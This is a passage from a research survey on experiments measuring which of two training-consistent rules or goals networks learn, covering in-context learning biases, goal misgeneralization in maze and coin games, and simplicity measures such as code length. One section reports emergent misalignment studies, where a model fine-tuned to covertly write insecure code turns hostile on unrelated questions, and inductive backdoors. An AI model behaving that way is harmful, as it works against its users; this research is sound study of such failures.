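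Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3 models in this way in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. The models strongly favoured sentiment over shallow features such as punctuation. Instructions and meaningful label words could change which feature the models used, but often failed to overcome a strong bias. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) compared models with people on six ambiguous classification tasks. Only models that were both very large and trained on human feedback approached or exceeded human accuracy.

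When a model reads examples in a prompt, its weights stay fixed, so SGD does not choose between the two rules. Earlier training has already determined how the model responds to ambiguous examples. A model therefore counts as one training run, however many prompts it answers. A comparison with randomly sampled weights would have to cover all of pretraining, which takes far too much compute to repeat hundreds of times for a large model.

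Prompts can also ask for the rule itself. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, gave seven models an incomplete description of a fictional world and asked for hypotheses that explain some observations. More than one set of hypotheses can explain the same observations. If the observations are that rats and squirrels are mammals, a model could propose a separate rule for each, or propose that all rodents are mammals. Their quality score divides the average number of times each proposed hypothesis is used in explaining the observations by the same average for the simplest set. In one of their examples, the five proposed hypotheses are used 10 times in total, an average of 2, while the three in the simplest set are used 9 times, an average of 3, so the score is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67.

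On the simplest problems, which had one hypothesis to find, the models were generally right more than 80% of the time. On more complex problems, they often gave hypotheses that explained everything but were not the simplest. This is compatible with simplicity bias in training, because the hypotheses a model writes down need not be simple in the same sense as the functions its weights can easily compute.

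### Narrow and broad lessons

Some fine-tuning datasets fit both a narrow lesson about one subject and a broad one about behaviour in general. If every training example contains harmful medical advice, a model could learn to give harmful advice only about medicine, or to be harmful whatever the subject. Asking the model about unrelated subjects shows which lesson it learned.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) came across an underspecified task in *Emergent Misalignment*, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. This broad effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, because the same code no longer fitted the lesson "act against the user". In the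 later *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began answering other questions as though it were living in the 19th century.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues created additional narrow datasets with broad effects. They note that experts surveyed before the original emergent misalignment result was published found it highly unexpected, so researchers' intuitions about which lesson is simpler were a poor guide. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced the effect with a much smaller change so they could study what the models had learned. They added adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights, to only nine layers of a 14-billion-parameter model.

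*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), by the same group, compares the two lessons directly. The group got a model to learn the narrow lesson, but they had to add a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. The broad solution was more efficient, meaning it achieved a lower loss for a weight change of the same size. It was also more stable, because its performance suffered less when they disturbed the weights. Finally, it changed the model's predictions more on the kind of text used in pretraining, which suggests that it was already useful to the original model.

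The efficiency result resembles what Puli and colleagues found in a linear model, where a shortcut gave larger margins for weights of the same size. It also means the two lessons were not quite equal during training, though both fitted the data. Ordinary fine-tuning on these datasets kept producing the broad effect, so a designer who wanted an informative count would need to adjust the balance between the lessons, for example by varying the strength of the penalty or the number of subjects in the data. The 20% figure also makes the result harder to classify, because a model that is harmful on some unrelated questions and normal on the rest has learned neither lesson exactly. The designer therefore has to set a threshold for the broad one.

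### When pretraining has already made a rule cheap

A designer can reasonably guess how difficult a rule is from its definition when the inputs are bit strings and the network is untrained. This is much harder with a pretrained model, because a rule that is long to write down may need only a small change to the weights if the model already computes most of it. For example, finding the main verb of a sentence takes far more work than checking for the word "the". The models that Warstadt and colleagues pretrained on smaller amounts of text usually learned the rule about "the", but the public RoBERTa usually learned the rule about the verb. The sentences and rules were the same, so the difference came from what the models had already learned.

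Inventing words reduces the help a model gets from pretraining. Sun and Saparov replaced real concepts with made-up ones such as "wumpus", so that the models could not rely on facts about real animals. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that giving familiar words new identities removed nearly all the transfer in their small models, which gives some reason to expect this to work. But a model can still use the English grammar around an invented noun, and a capable model can infer from "Every wumpus is a mammal" that a wumpus is a kind of animal.

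A designer can also swap the roles of the words or features. Suppose the simple rule is that a sentence contains "blick", and the complex one is that "dax" comes before "wug". In a second dataset, the simple rule could be that a sentence contains "dax", and the complex one that "blick" comes before "wug". If models learn the simple rule just as often, the particular words probably don't matter. If the result changes, something about the words is affecting it, perhaps how the model splits them into tokens.

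*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (Cacioli, 2026) trained small models from scratch on sentences with patterns such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", where the made-up adjectives stood for shape, colour and texture. Every blicket had the same shape, but colour and texture varied. In a condition with swapped features, some categories had a constant texture instead of a constant shape. For these categories, the models chose the right texture 98–100% of the time when the test kept the sentence pattern paired with them, but only 14–24% of the time when it gave the noun alone. The models had relied on the sentence pattern, a third solution that a test with the usual patterns would have missed.

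The study's main result is less convincing. Across 120 runs, the models always recalled the shapes of known categories but scored 50–52% on new nouns, which Cacioli interprets as a failure to learn that shape defines categories. As described, though, the model had to choose between two shapes for a noun it had never seen. Even a model that had learned that shape defines categories would have had to guess which shape was right. A fairer test would first show the model one example of the new category, then have it judge whether another object of the same shape or the same texture belongs to it.

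Training small models from scratch removes the influence of pretraining and takes little enough compute to allow hundreds of runs, but researchers may want to study that influence. In MSGS, a consistent tendency towards linguistic rules appeared only between 1 billion and 30 billion words of pretraining, so experiments with smaller models would have predicted the wrong rule for the 30-billion-word model. To make claims about a particular pretrained model, a designer has to measure how easily that model learns each rule separately, and repeat the measurement whenever the model changes.

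## Building reinforcement learning environments with two possible goals

A classifier shows which rule it learned in a single answer, but an agent has to take many actions before anyone can tell which goal it is pursuing. It can therefore fail a disambiguating test either because it learned the proxy goal or because it can't carry out the task. Suppose researchers train a mouse in a maze game to find cheese that always lies in the top right corner, and the mouse then fails to reach cheese placed elsewhere. Walking straight to the corner would be evidence that it learned the wrong goal, but bumping into walls until time ran out would not.

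*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralization in a way that separates it from capability failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible at all. The paper takes the term from Rohin Shah and colleagues, who use it for a system that competently pursues a goal that led to good performance in training but doesn't in new situations.

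To apply the definition, a researcher must recognise capable behaviour without assuming what the goal is. Langosco and colleagues compare how probable a recorded path would be if the agent were heading for some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were following a fixed table of responses to whatever was in front of it. They average over all possible goals and all possible tables. On scripted paths in a 20 by 20 grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a walker going to the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for a walker that moved at random until it crossed a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes too large for more complex environments, so most experiments use simpler checks, such as how long the agent takes to reach anything.

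### The recipe

The designer starts with a program that generates many levels, because an agent trained on only a few can memorise sequences of moves that fail in any new layout. In every training level, the same policies must be best for both goals. The designer then creates test levels where the two goals have different best policies, keeping the walls, obstacles and difficulty as they were in training. Finally, the designer checks that the agent is competent, preferably on the test levels, by measuring something that both goals require.

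Langosco and colleagues built four environments this way by modifying Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games that generate their own levels.

| Environment | Training levels | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Test levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Get the coin | Move right | Coin anywhere |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | Cheese anywhere |
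| Maze with a line | One yellow line | Reach the line | Reach the yellow object | A red line and a yellow gem |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Open chests | Collect keys | Twice as many keys as chests |

The agents received only screen pixels as input. Each trained for 200 million steps, usually on 100,000 levels, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method that makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. One run took about 30 hours on a graphics processor. Langosco and colleagues report consistent results across multiple random seeds but don't say how many, so their experiments establish that agents can end up pursuing the proxy goal instead of the intended one, but not how often this happens.

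### A coin, a wall and a direction

In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. When the coin was in a random place in the test levels, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes hit it by accident. Langosco and colleagues measured how often this happens by making the coin invisible. Even agents that had always found the coin at the end of the level during training missed a visible coin slightly less often than an invisible one. They may therefore have kept a weak tendency to go for the coin, which the high failure rate alone would not show.

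"Move right" is only one of the proxies that fit the training levels. The coin was always next to a wall, so the agent could have learned to go to the wall instead. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to tell these two proxies apart. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going through it every time.

PPO trains two connected parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and across 950 images it was about the same with or without a visible coin. The critic had learned to predict high reward near the wall, even though the actor's learned behavior was to move right. A designer who inferred an agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have named the wrong proxy, so the count should be based on what the agent does.

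Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failures. In a set of 100,000 levels, that would be about 2,000 in which an agent that runs to the end could miss the reward.

The proxy was harder to correct in the maze with cheese. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising. The discount on delayed reward may partly explain this. Each step of delay multiplied the reward by 0.999, so an agent that went to the corner first and then walked six extra steps to the cheese lost only 0.6% of its return. Training therefore put little pressure on the agent to change its route, even though the cheese was rarely in the exact corner.

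### Colour against shape

In the maze with a line, every object appears in a random place, so the agent cannot choose by location. In the test, the agent chose between a yellow gem, which matched the training target's colour, and a red line, which matched its shape. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding runs in which it had to cross the red line to get there.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found a flaw in this test in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. The game draws each level at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking made lines completely invisible about half the time, but gems only about 20% of the time. In many of the tests, the agent could therefore see only a gem. The yellow of the gem also differed slightly from the yellow of the line.

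They redrew the objects in pure colours and used only 5 by 5 mazes without dead ends, so that the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. This cut a training run from about 40 GPU hours to 40 GPU minutes, mainly because the agents needed far fewer steps to learn. At that speed, 100 runs on one GPU take about 67 hours instead of 4,000.

They then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which set both the initial weights and the training levels. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 new levels and measured competence by average episode length, which was about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one that moved at random. They plotted this length against the share of levels in which the agent chose the gem, which distinguished agents that had changed their goal from those that had lost their skill.

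Most agents stayed competent and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. Several were just as competent but had no preference. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line, but others still chose the gem. An agent's apparent preference for colour or shape could therefore depend on the line's colour and on the seed.

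Their explanation is that the agents learned to detect the target through one colour channel. A computer image stores separate red, green and blue values for each pixel, and pure yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can find a yellow line equally well by looking for red or for green. If it relies on green, a red line is very hard for it to see, and it goes to the yellow gem because that is the only target it detects. This looks like a preference for colour over shape, but the agent may never have compared the two objects.

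The game's background textures contain uneven amounts of the three colours, which could make one channel more useful. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the lines explained 56% of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line. This is good evidence for the channel account, but it leaves much of the variation unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had apparently learned something about shape as well.

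Another result fits the account less well. Agents trained on a red line against a black background had only one colour channel to learn from, so the researchers expected them all to generalise the same way. But when given a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, the agents again split about evenly, even though the yellow line looks exactly like the training target in the red channel. Perhaps the added green led some agents to choose the gem, but nobody has tested that.

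The red and green lines are a promising pair for counting outcomes. Neither is chosen every time, both have the same shape, and the designer could gradually change how often each is chosen by making the yellow training target slightly redder or greener.

Detecting rare outcomes takes many more runs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents on a white line, which appears in all three colour channels, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did well on most tests but worse than random movement when both objects were lines with a single-channel colour. If an outcome occurs once in 512 runs, an experiment with 100 runs has an 82% chance of missing it.

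### When the proxy is a step towards the goal

Tasks often require an intermediate step, which a designer can use as another kind of proxy. In the keys-and-chests environment, opening a chest uses up one key and is the only way to earn a reward. When there are twice as many chests as keys, every key is useful, so a good policy collects them all. Half the keys are useless when that ratio is reversed.

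In the test levels, Langosco and colleagues' agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest. The delay gained them nothing and lowered their discounted return. This is a detour test, in which the designer places the proxy object off the best route and sees whether the agent takes extra steps to reach it. An agent whose only goal is to open chests has no reason to do so. The test can't be used in games that end when the agent reaches the first object.

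The two goals don't match exactly in training, though. An agent that only collected keys would earn nothing, so the learned goal must include visiting some chests. Langosco and colleagues describe this goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest agents learn it because keys give more frequent feedback than chests while still predicting the reward.

A competence check can also be ambiguous in this environment. The screen displays pictures of the collected keys in a corner, and agents occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach them. Such an agent could be pursuing keys too eagerly, or it could be unable to tell a key from a picture of one. If the designer records getting stuck as a separate outcome, they don't have to decide between these descriptions.

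### How many levels must separate the goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built simpler versions of two of these environments, the corner maze and keys and chests. They also built a third, the dish maze, where the cheese and a dish share a square in training but are on different squares in the test. Each environment is a 13 by 13 grid with randomly placed walls.

The agent receives a stack of grids instead of pixels, and each grid marks where one kind of thing is. The cheese has one grid, but in the main experiments the dish has six identical ones. The copies add no information and are meant to make the dish easier for the network to learn. Designers can therefore vary the number of copies to adjust complexity, much as Hermann and colleagues amplified continuous features.

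The designers varied the share of training levels that separate the two goals, testing 0%, 100% and a range from 0.001% to 10%. Their standard method, domain randomization, draws every batch of levels from the same fixed mixture. Agents stopped pursuing the proxy at about 10% in the corner maze and in keys and chests, but at 1% in the dish maze. Agents trained below these thresholds still did well on ordinary levels and earned a high return when scored on the proxy goal, so they had kept their skills.

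Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this with training based on regret, which is how far an agent's return on a level falls short of the best possible. An adversary, the part of the program that selects levels, looks for high-regret levels and gives the agent more of them. An agent that heads for the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't, so the adversary should keep choosing levels with the cheese elsewhere until the agent learns to go to the cheese. Sadek and colleagues prove that if the agent can observe the whole level, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable is also within ε of the best return on any mixture of the available levels. In theory, this works however rare the levels that separate the two goals are.

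In practice, the adversary has to find and recognise these levels. One version, a form of prioritized level replay, saves levels the generator has already produced and repeats the ones with the highest estimated regret. Another, called ACCEL, also makes edited copies of them. In the corner maze, all versions worked when 1% of the levels separated the goals, and some worked with fewer. ACCEL worked well in all three environments at every share of such levels above zero, but only with a regret estimate based on the exact best return. The researchers could calculate that return because the mazes were simple.

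A more realistic estimate uses the highest return that the agent has achieved on the level. This failed badly in keys and chests, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomization. Levels with only a few chests rarely yield a high return by chance, so the estimate of the best possible return was too low, and the adversary had no incentive to select the levels that mattered most.

If no generated level separates the goals, the adversary has no such levels to amplify. But if its edits can move the cheese, they can create these levels, so ACCEL could prevent the misgeneralization even from a starting share of zero.

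Changing the selection of levels during training affects experiments that count how often agents learn each goal when both fit all the training data. A program that edits levels may create some that separate the goals, and one that repeats difficult levels can turn a few accidental exceptions into a large share of what the agent sees. The rate at which the goals agree would then change during training, possibly by a different amount for each seed. Drawing levels from a fixed mixture avoids this change, and the designer should record the levels that the agent played.

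The reported returns are also averages over seeds (eight in the corner maze), so like Paren's averages they don't show whether each run produced an agent that pursued only one of the goals. To examine individual agents, Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one from each condition and tested it on 122 levels with the same walls and starting square, moving only the cheese. With more separating levels in training, or a better adversary, the agent could reach the cheese in a larger share of the positions. At least some agents were therefore between the two goals, reliably reaching the cheese in some positions but not in others.

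### Distance, delay and objects in the way

Which of two objects an agent reaches first depends on where they are as well as on what the agent learned to value. If it reaches object A first in half of its test episodes and object B first in the other half, it may be indifferent and go to whichever is nearer. It could also be wandering, or it could prefer A and keep running into B on the way.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured this last effect by training agents to reach a yellow line and then adding an invisible object to the maze. The agents stepped on the object before reaching the line about 20% of the time. The researchers treated a score of 80% as a full preference, because even an agent that always headed for the same target would score no higher. The 20% rate is so high because a 5 by 5 maze offers few routes. It would be lower in a bigger or more open maze, so each environment needs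 its own baseline.

Discounting determines how much a shorter path should matter. Suppose the agent values A at 1 and B at b, reaching either ends the episode, and each step multiplies the value by γ. If A is d_A steps away and B is d_B steps away, an optimal agent chooses B when b·γ^(d_B) > γ^(d_A), which means B must be more than ln(1/b) ÷ ln(1/γ) steps nearer than A. The table gives this threshold for two discount factors, the 0.999 of Langosco and colleagues and the 0.95 of Brown and Young.

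| Value of B, if A is worth 1 | Head start needed, γ = 0.95 | Head start needed, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 steps | 105 steps |
| 0.6 | 10 steps | 511 steps |
| 0.1 | 45 steps | 2,301 steps |

With γ = 0.999, an agent that valued B at 90% of A would still choose A in every maze of ordinary size, so a test couldn't distinguish it from an agent that didn't value B at all. If the two values were equal, the agent would always go to the nearer object. A tiny difference in value can thus turn an even split between A and B into a choice of A every time. With γ = 0.95, varying the distances gives much more information about how the agent values the two objects. A penalty for each step has a similar effect. If A was worth 1 and B 0.6, with a penalty of 0.1 per step and no discounting, B would need to be only four steps nearer to match A.

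To find out whether an agent values both objects, the designer can keep the walls and starting square fixed and move one object at a time. An agent that values only A will choose it at every distance, apart from accidental contact with B. An agent that values both will switch to B once B is near enough, and the designer can estimate b from the switching point. An agent with no working skills will show no clear relation to distance, except that it will bump into near objects more often. Real networks don't calculate discounted returns exactly, and they may detect near objects more easily than far ones. As a control, the designer can repeat the test with an object that the agent has no reason to value.

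In training levels, discounting favours the goal with the shorter route, as a step penalty does. Placing the cheese on the dish avoids this problem because both goals then have the same shortest path.

### Agents trained on one goal after another

Many agents learn several tasks in sequence, and an earlier goal may affect which of two later goals an agent learns, much as pretraining affects which rule a language model learns. Brown and Young tested this with objects that combine a colour and a shape. They trained one agent on each of 12 objects, then further trained a copy of each agent on each of 8 objects. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two.

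Each of the 108 agents then faced every possible pair of 24 objects, including some with a new colour or shape. That made 276 test environments, with 100 episodes in each. The agents' training did not determine how they should choose between two objects they had never seen together.

Their choices were nevertheless fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. The difference between two objects' scores predicts how often the agent will choose one over the other. This replaces 276 separate choices with 24 numbers, which works only if the choices don't conflict, as they would if an agent preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

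This percentage is an average over a larger group of 298 agents, most of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. It also excludes pairs whose shares differed by less than 10 percentage points. With 100 episodes, chance alone produces differences of about that size, so even perfect scores would get some of the remaining close pairs wrong. The scores also pool all distances, so a middling score difference may hide an agent that chooses the nearer object.

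Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found, but the result depended heavily on which shape was used. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the least influence. Changing one small picture can reverse the preference, so it makes little sense to ask whether agents in general prefer colour or shape. A designer can use this to choose features that are more evenly matched, since red and diamond are much closer in influence than red and cross.

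Agents kept their earlier goals after training on new ones. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly valued blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage never rewarded either. When the two training objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and the new feature gained less value. For example, an agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses learned to value crosses much less than an agent trained on red crosses from the beginning, because it could already find the new object by its colour and had little left to learn.

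Brown and Young explain these effects with a model that gives each feature a value and adds these up for each object. Training on an object raises its total to a fixed target, and the more easily learned feature gets more of the increase. The example below sets the target at 100 and uses the strengths they fitted for red (4.5), diamond (3.5) and cross (8.9). It starts all values at zero and ignores the smaller effects that features have on one another.

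| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 34 | 0 | 66 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 71 | 44 | 29 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 71 | 29 | 66 |

In the second row, the red diamond stage brings red to 56 and diamond to 44. A red cross is then already worth 56, so the next stage adds only 44 points, 29 to cross and 15 to red. Reversing the stages more than doubles the final value of cross. If the two objects share no feature, order makes no difference in the simplified model, and Brown and Young found no strong order effects in those cases.

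The full model has 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents. It predicted the preferred object in 79% to 88% of clear cases, depending on whether the measure included episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version that used only the last training stage was right in 72% to 77%. But a version that used all the stages without their order did almost as well as the full model, so order explains little of the overall variation, though it had visible effects in particular pairs. The full model had a larger advantage when Brown and Young fitted it to agents with one stage and used it to predict those with two.

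Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed. This hardly affects their finding that an individual agent's choices are consistent, because that finding depends on many choices by the same agent. However, the study gives no selection frequency for any sequence of goals. For example, only one agent was trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that another seed can reverse a preference. Brown and Young argue that their many combinations of colours and shapes play a similar role to repeated seeds, which is reasonable for averages over many sequences. But all 96 two-stage agents started as copies of the same 12, so any quirk in one of the originals could appear in eight two-stage agents. The averages for single-stage agents rest on only three agents for each shape and four for each colour.

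With more seeds, a designer could use an earlier training stage as a complexity setting. In the simplified model, an untrained agent that learns to reach a red cross ends up valuing its shape about twice as much as its colour. If it has first learned to reach red diamonds, it ends up valuing colour more than twice as much as shape. The final training levels are the same in both cases, and colour and shape each predict the reward perfectly. By varying the length of the first stage, the designer could look for the point at which agents choose crosses and red objects equally often.

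## Measuring how simple each rule is and matching the two

A designer can make one rule harder to learn by changing the number of bits in a parity, the gap between two hues or the length of an earlier training stage. To choose a useful value, the designer needs to know how much the two rules differ in difficulty.

If every network learns the same rule, the count gives only an upper bound on how often networks learn the other one. For example, if 100 out of 100 networks learn the proxy, the true frequency of the intended rule is probably below 3%, but it could be 2% or one in a billion. The effect of any change to the experiment is also very hard to detect. Suppose a training method doubles the odds of the intended rule. If the two rules were equally likely at first, the intended rule's frequency would rise from 50% to 67%, and about 130 runs per method would usually be enough to detect the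 difference. If the odds were 1 to 1,000 at first, the frequency would rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, and detecting the difference would take more than 20,000 runs per method.

### Measures of simplicity

A rule's program length is the number of bits in the shortest computer program that computes it. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes that at most 2^k predictors can have descriptions of k bits or fewer if no description is the beginning of another. Short rules are therefore scarce, so a short rule that fits many examples is unlikely to do so by accident. Under the minimum description length principle, a learner should choose the shortest rule that fits the data.

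No procedure can find the shortest program in general, although a designer can still compare two simple programs by eye. A bigger problem is that ranking rules by program length can give a different order from ranking them by how easily a network learns them. A program for a 14-bit parity multiplies 14 bits. A program for a 14-bit staircase does the same multiplication and also adds up the running products, so it is slightly longer, but a network learns the staircase much more easily.

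*Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) explains why a measure of difficulty has to take the learner into account. Encrypting an image without loss preserves its information about the label but makes the label much harder to predict. A program that decrypts the image and then applies the original rule might be only slightly longer than one that applies the rule alone, but a network might never learn to do the same.

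Linear decodability before training involves the network and is easy to measure. It gave the right order for Hermann and Lampinen's rendered shapes, but Hermann and colleagues describe the pattern only as typical, so there may be exceptions. It is also less useful for comparing rules such as six-bit and ten-bit parities, because a linear classifier on an untrained network may do no better than chance on either.

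Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use a related measure based on the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. In a very wide network, the kernel stays almost constant during training, and it splits the training labels into separate patterns, each with an eigenvalue κ. With squared error, the error on a pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηκt), where η is the learning rate and t is the training time, so the network learns a pattern with ten times the eigenvalue in a tenth of the time. Lim and colleagues measure a feature's availability by how closely it matches the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. In real-world image data, shortcuts were more available than the intended features but less predictive.

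In Lim and colleagues' analysis of linear networks, a feature's eigenvalue also depends on how many training examples have that feature, so a designer who uses this measure has to calculate it on the actual training inputs. Lim and colleagues also found that the preference for shortcuts could persist when they penalised large margins, which means Puli and colleagues' explanation based on margins is incomplete.

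The most direct measure is the number of examples or training steps a network needs to learn each rule on its own. Murali and colleagues mention a version for single examples, the number of steps after which the network never again gets that example wrong. Counting examples can rank the rules differently from counting steps. Paren's Transformer could learn long parities perfectly from a large dataset, but only with many more steps than it needed for shorter ones. The result also depends on the accuracy the designer requires, since a network may reach 90% quickly on one rule and then take a long time to reach 99%.

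**Prediction depth** measures how many layers a trained network needs to classify an input. At each layer, a simple classifier predicts the input's label from the labels of the training examples with the most similar internal representations. The prediction depth is the earliest layer after which this prediction no longer changes. Murali and colleagues averaged it over each of several image datasets, using a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network. They then joined pairs of images, as Shah and colleagues had done, with the proxy above the intended image. To test the trained networks, they replaced the proxy with blank pixels. The table gives accuracy over four runs, with mean prediction depths in brackets.

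| Proxy image | Intended image | Accuracy without the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle photograph (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 98.95 ± 0.30% |
| MNIST digit (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 50.75 ± 2.96% |
| Vehicle photograph (6.8) | Japanese character (5.0) | 98.30 ± 1.08% |
| MNIST digit (2.2) | Japanese character (5.0) | 50.48 ± 2.64% |
| Vehicle photograph (6.8) | MNIST digit (2.2) | 99.5 ± 0.66% |
| Japanese character, with a white patch in one class (1.1) | MNIST digit (2.2) | 68.78 ± 20.03% |

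In the first five pairs, the mean depths differed by at least 1.7 layers, and the networks relied almost entirely on the easier image. In the last pair, the depths differed by 1.1 layers, and the four networks gave very different results. This is the only pair in the table that would be much use for counting, but one pair and four runs are too few to establish how small the difference has to be.

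Prediction depth also depends on the design of the network. Murali and colleagues give the example of even and odd digits marked with a white patch in the bottom left or bottom right corner. A fully connected network can learn to use the patch's location, but a design called Deep Sets cannot, because it processes pieces of the image without regard to their position.

The sampling baseline estimates a rule's share of weight space, which doesn't depend on how a network moves through that space during training. Estimating this share requires special methods, because almost no randomly drawn weights fit a training set unless the set is very small.

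| Measure | What the designer needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Program length | A programming language and a short program for each rule | Can give the opposite order to a network's |
| Linear decodability before training | An untrained network and a linear classifier | Cannot rank two rules if both are at chance |
| Examples or steps to learn the rule alone | Repeated training on each rule | Depends on the accuracy required |
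| Prediction depth | A trained network with several layers | Not comparable across network designs |
| Code length | Networks trained on datasets of increasing size | Depends on the training method |
| Share of weight space | An estimate based on random weights | Very hard to estimate for rare rules |

### Code length as summed excess loss

Code length summarizes the whole learning curve as a number of bits. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, calculated it for deep networks using prequential ("predictive sequential") coding.

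A sender who knows the labels of a dataset wants to transmit them to a receiver who has only the inputs. Both have the same untrained network, training program and random seed. If a network gives the correct label a probability p, a good code can send that label in about −log₂ p bits. With an untrained network that gives each of two labels a probability of one half, each label therefore takes 1 bit. The sender transmits a first block of labels at this rate. Both then train their copies of the network on that block, and the sender uses the improved network to encode the next one. They repeat this until the receiver has every label.

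The receiver can now train exactly the same final network as the sender, even though nobody has sent any weights. The message must therefore have contained whatever the network needed to learn the rule. To separate this from the cost of the labels themselves, the designer subtracts what the labels would have cost if both people had used the final network from the beginning. What remains is the summed excess loss:

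code length ≈ Σᵢ (loss on example i before training on its block − loss on example i with the final network)

The losses must be in bits. On a graph of loss against the number of training examples, the code length is the area between the learning curve and its final level.

Suppose a designer measures two rules, each with blocks of 10, 10, 20, 40 and 80 examples, and the final network has zero loss on both.

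| Examples in block | Loss on rule A | Bits for rule A | Loss on rule B | Bits for rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 8 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 8 | 0.9 | 18 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.5 | 20 |
| 80 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 8 |
| **Total** | | **30** | | **66** |

The measurement has to continue until the network has learned both rules. If it stopped after the first 80 examples, the final loss on rule B would be 0.1 instead of zero, and rule B's code length would be only 50 bits. Block sizes also affect code length. Merging the first two blocks would raise rule A's total to 32 bits, because the network could not improve until it had seen 20 examples, while rule B's total would stay at 66 bits. Designers should therefore use the same blocks for both rules.

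In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used 40 blocks of increasing size and started training on each larger dataset with the weights from the previous one. Starting from new random weights each time takes more computing but is closer to a counting experiment, in which every network starts untrained. Three of their 99 networks on one image dataset had negative code lengths, even though a description can't have a negative length. These networks had training accuracies below 25%, so the designer should check that the final network has learned the rule.

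Researchers also disagree about which final loss to subtract. Yang, Shi and colleagues subtract the loss on the training data. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the loss on new data. The two versions give almost the same result when a network learns a rule perfectly, but can differ greatly when it memorises. Suppose 160 labels come from coin flips. Sending them takes about 160 bits, and a large network can then memorise them all. Subtracting its training loss of zero leaves 160 bits, the amount it had to memorise. Subtracting its loss on new coin flips, 1 bit per label, leaves zero, because it has learned no rule that applies to other data. The version with new data is safer for matching rules, because subtracting the training loss can make memorising look like learning a complex rule.

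Some of the bits measured for a language model may also come from learning how to format its answers. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. If learning the format adds 20 bits to each rule in the table, the difference between them is still 36 bits, but the ratio falls from 2.2 to about 1.7. This is a weakness of ratios such as the one Lovering and colleagues used to compare features.

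### What a difference in bits would mean

For an idealized learner, code length is directly connected to how often each rule wins. Suppose the learner starts by giving every possible rule a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the rule's code length, and scales the weights to add up to 1. The learner discards any rule that a label contradicts. The probability it gives to each new label is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to rules predicting that label. Multiplying these probabilities over the whole dataset gives the total weight of the surviving rules, because every intermediate total cancels. If only one rule survives, the product is its scaled initial weight w, so encoding the labels takes exactly −log2(w) bits.

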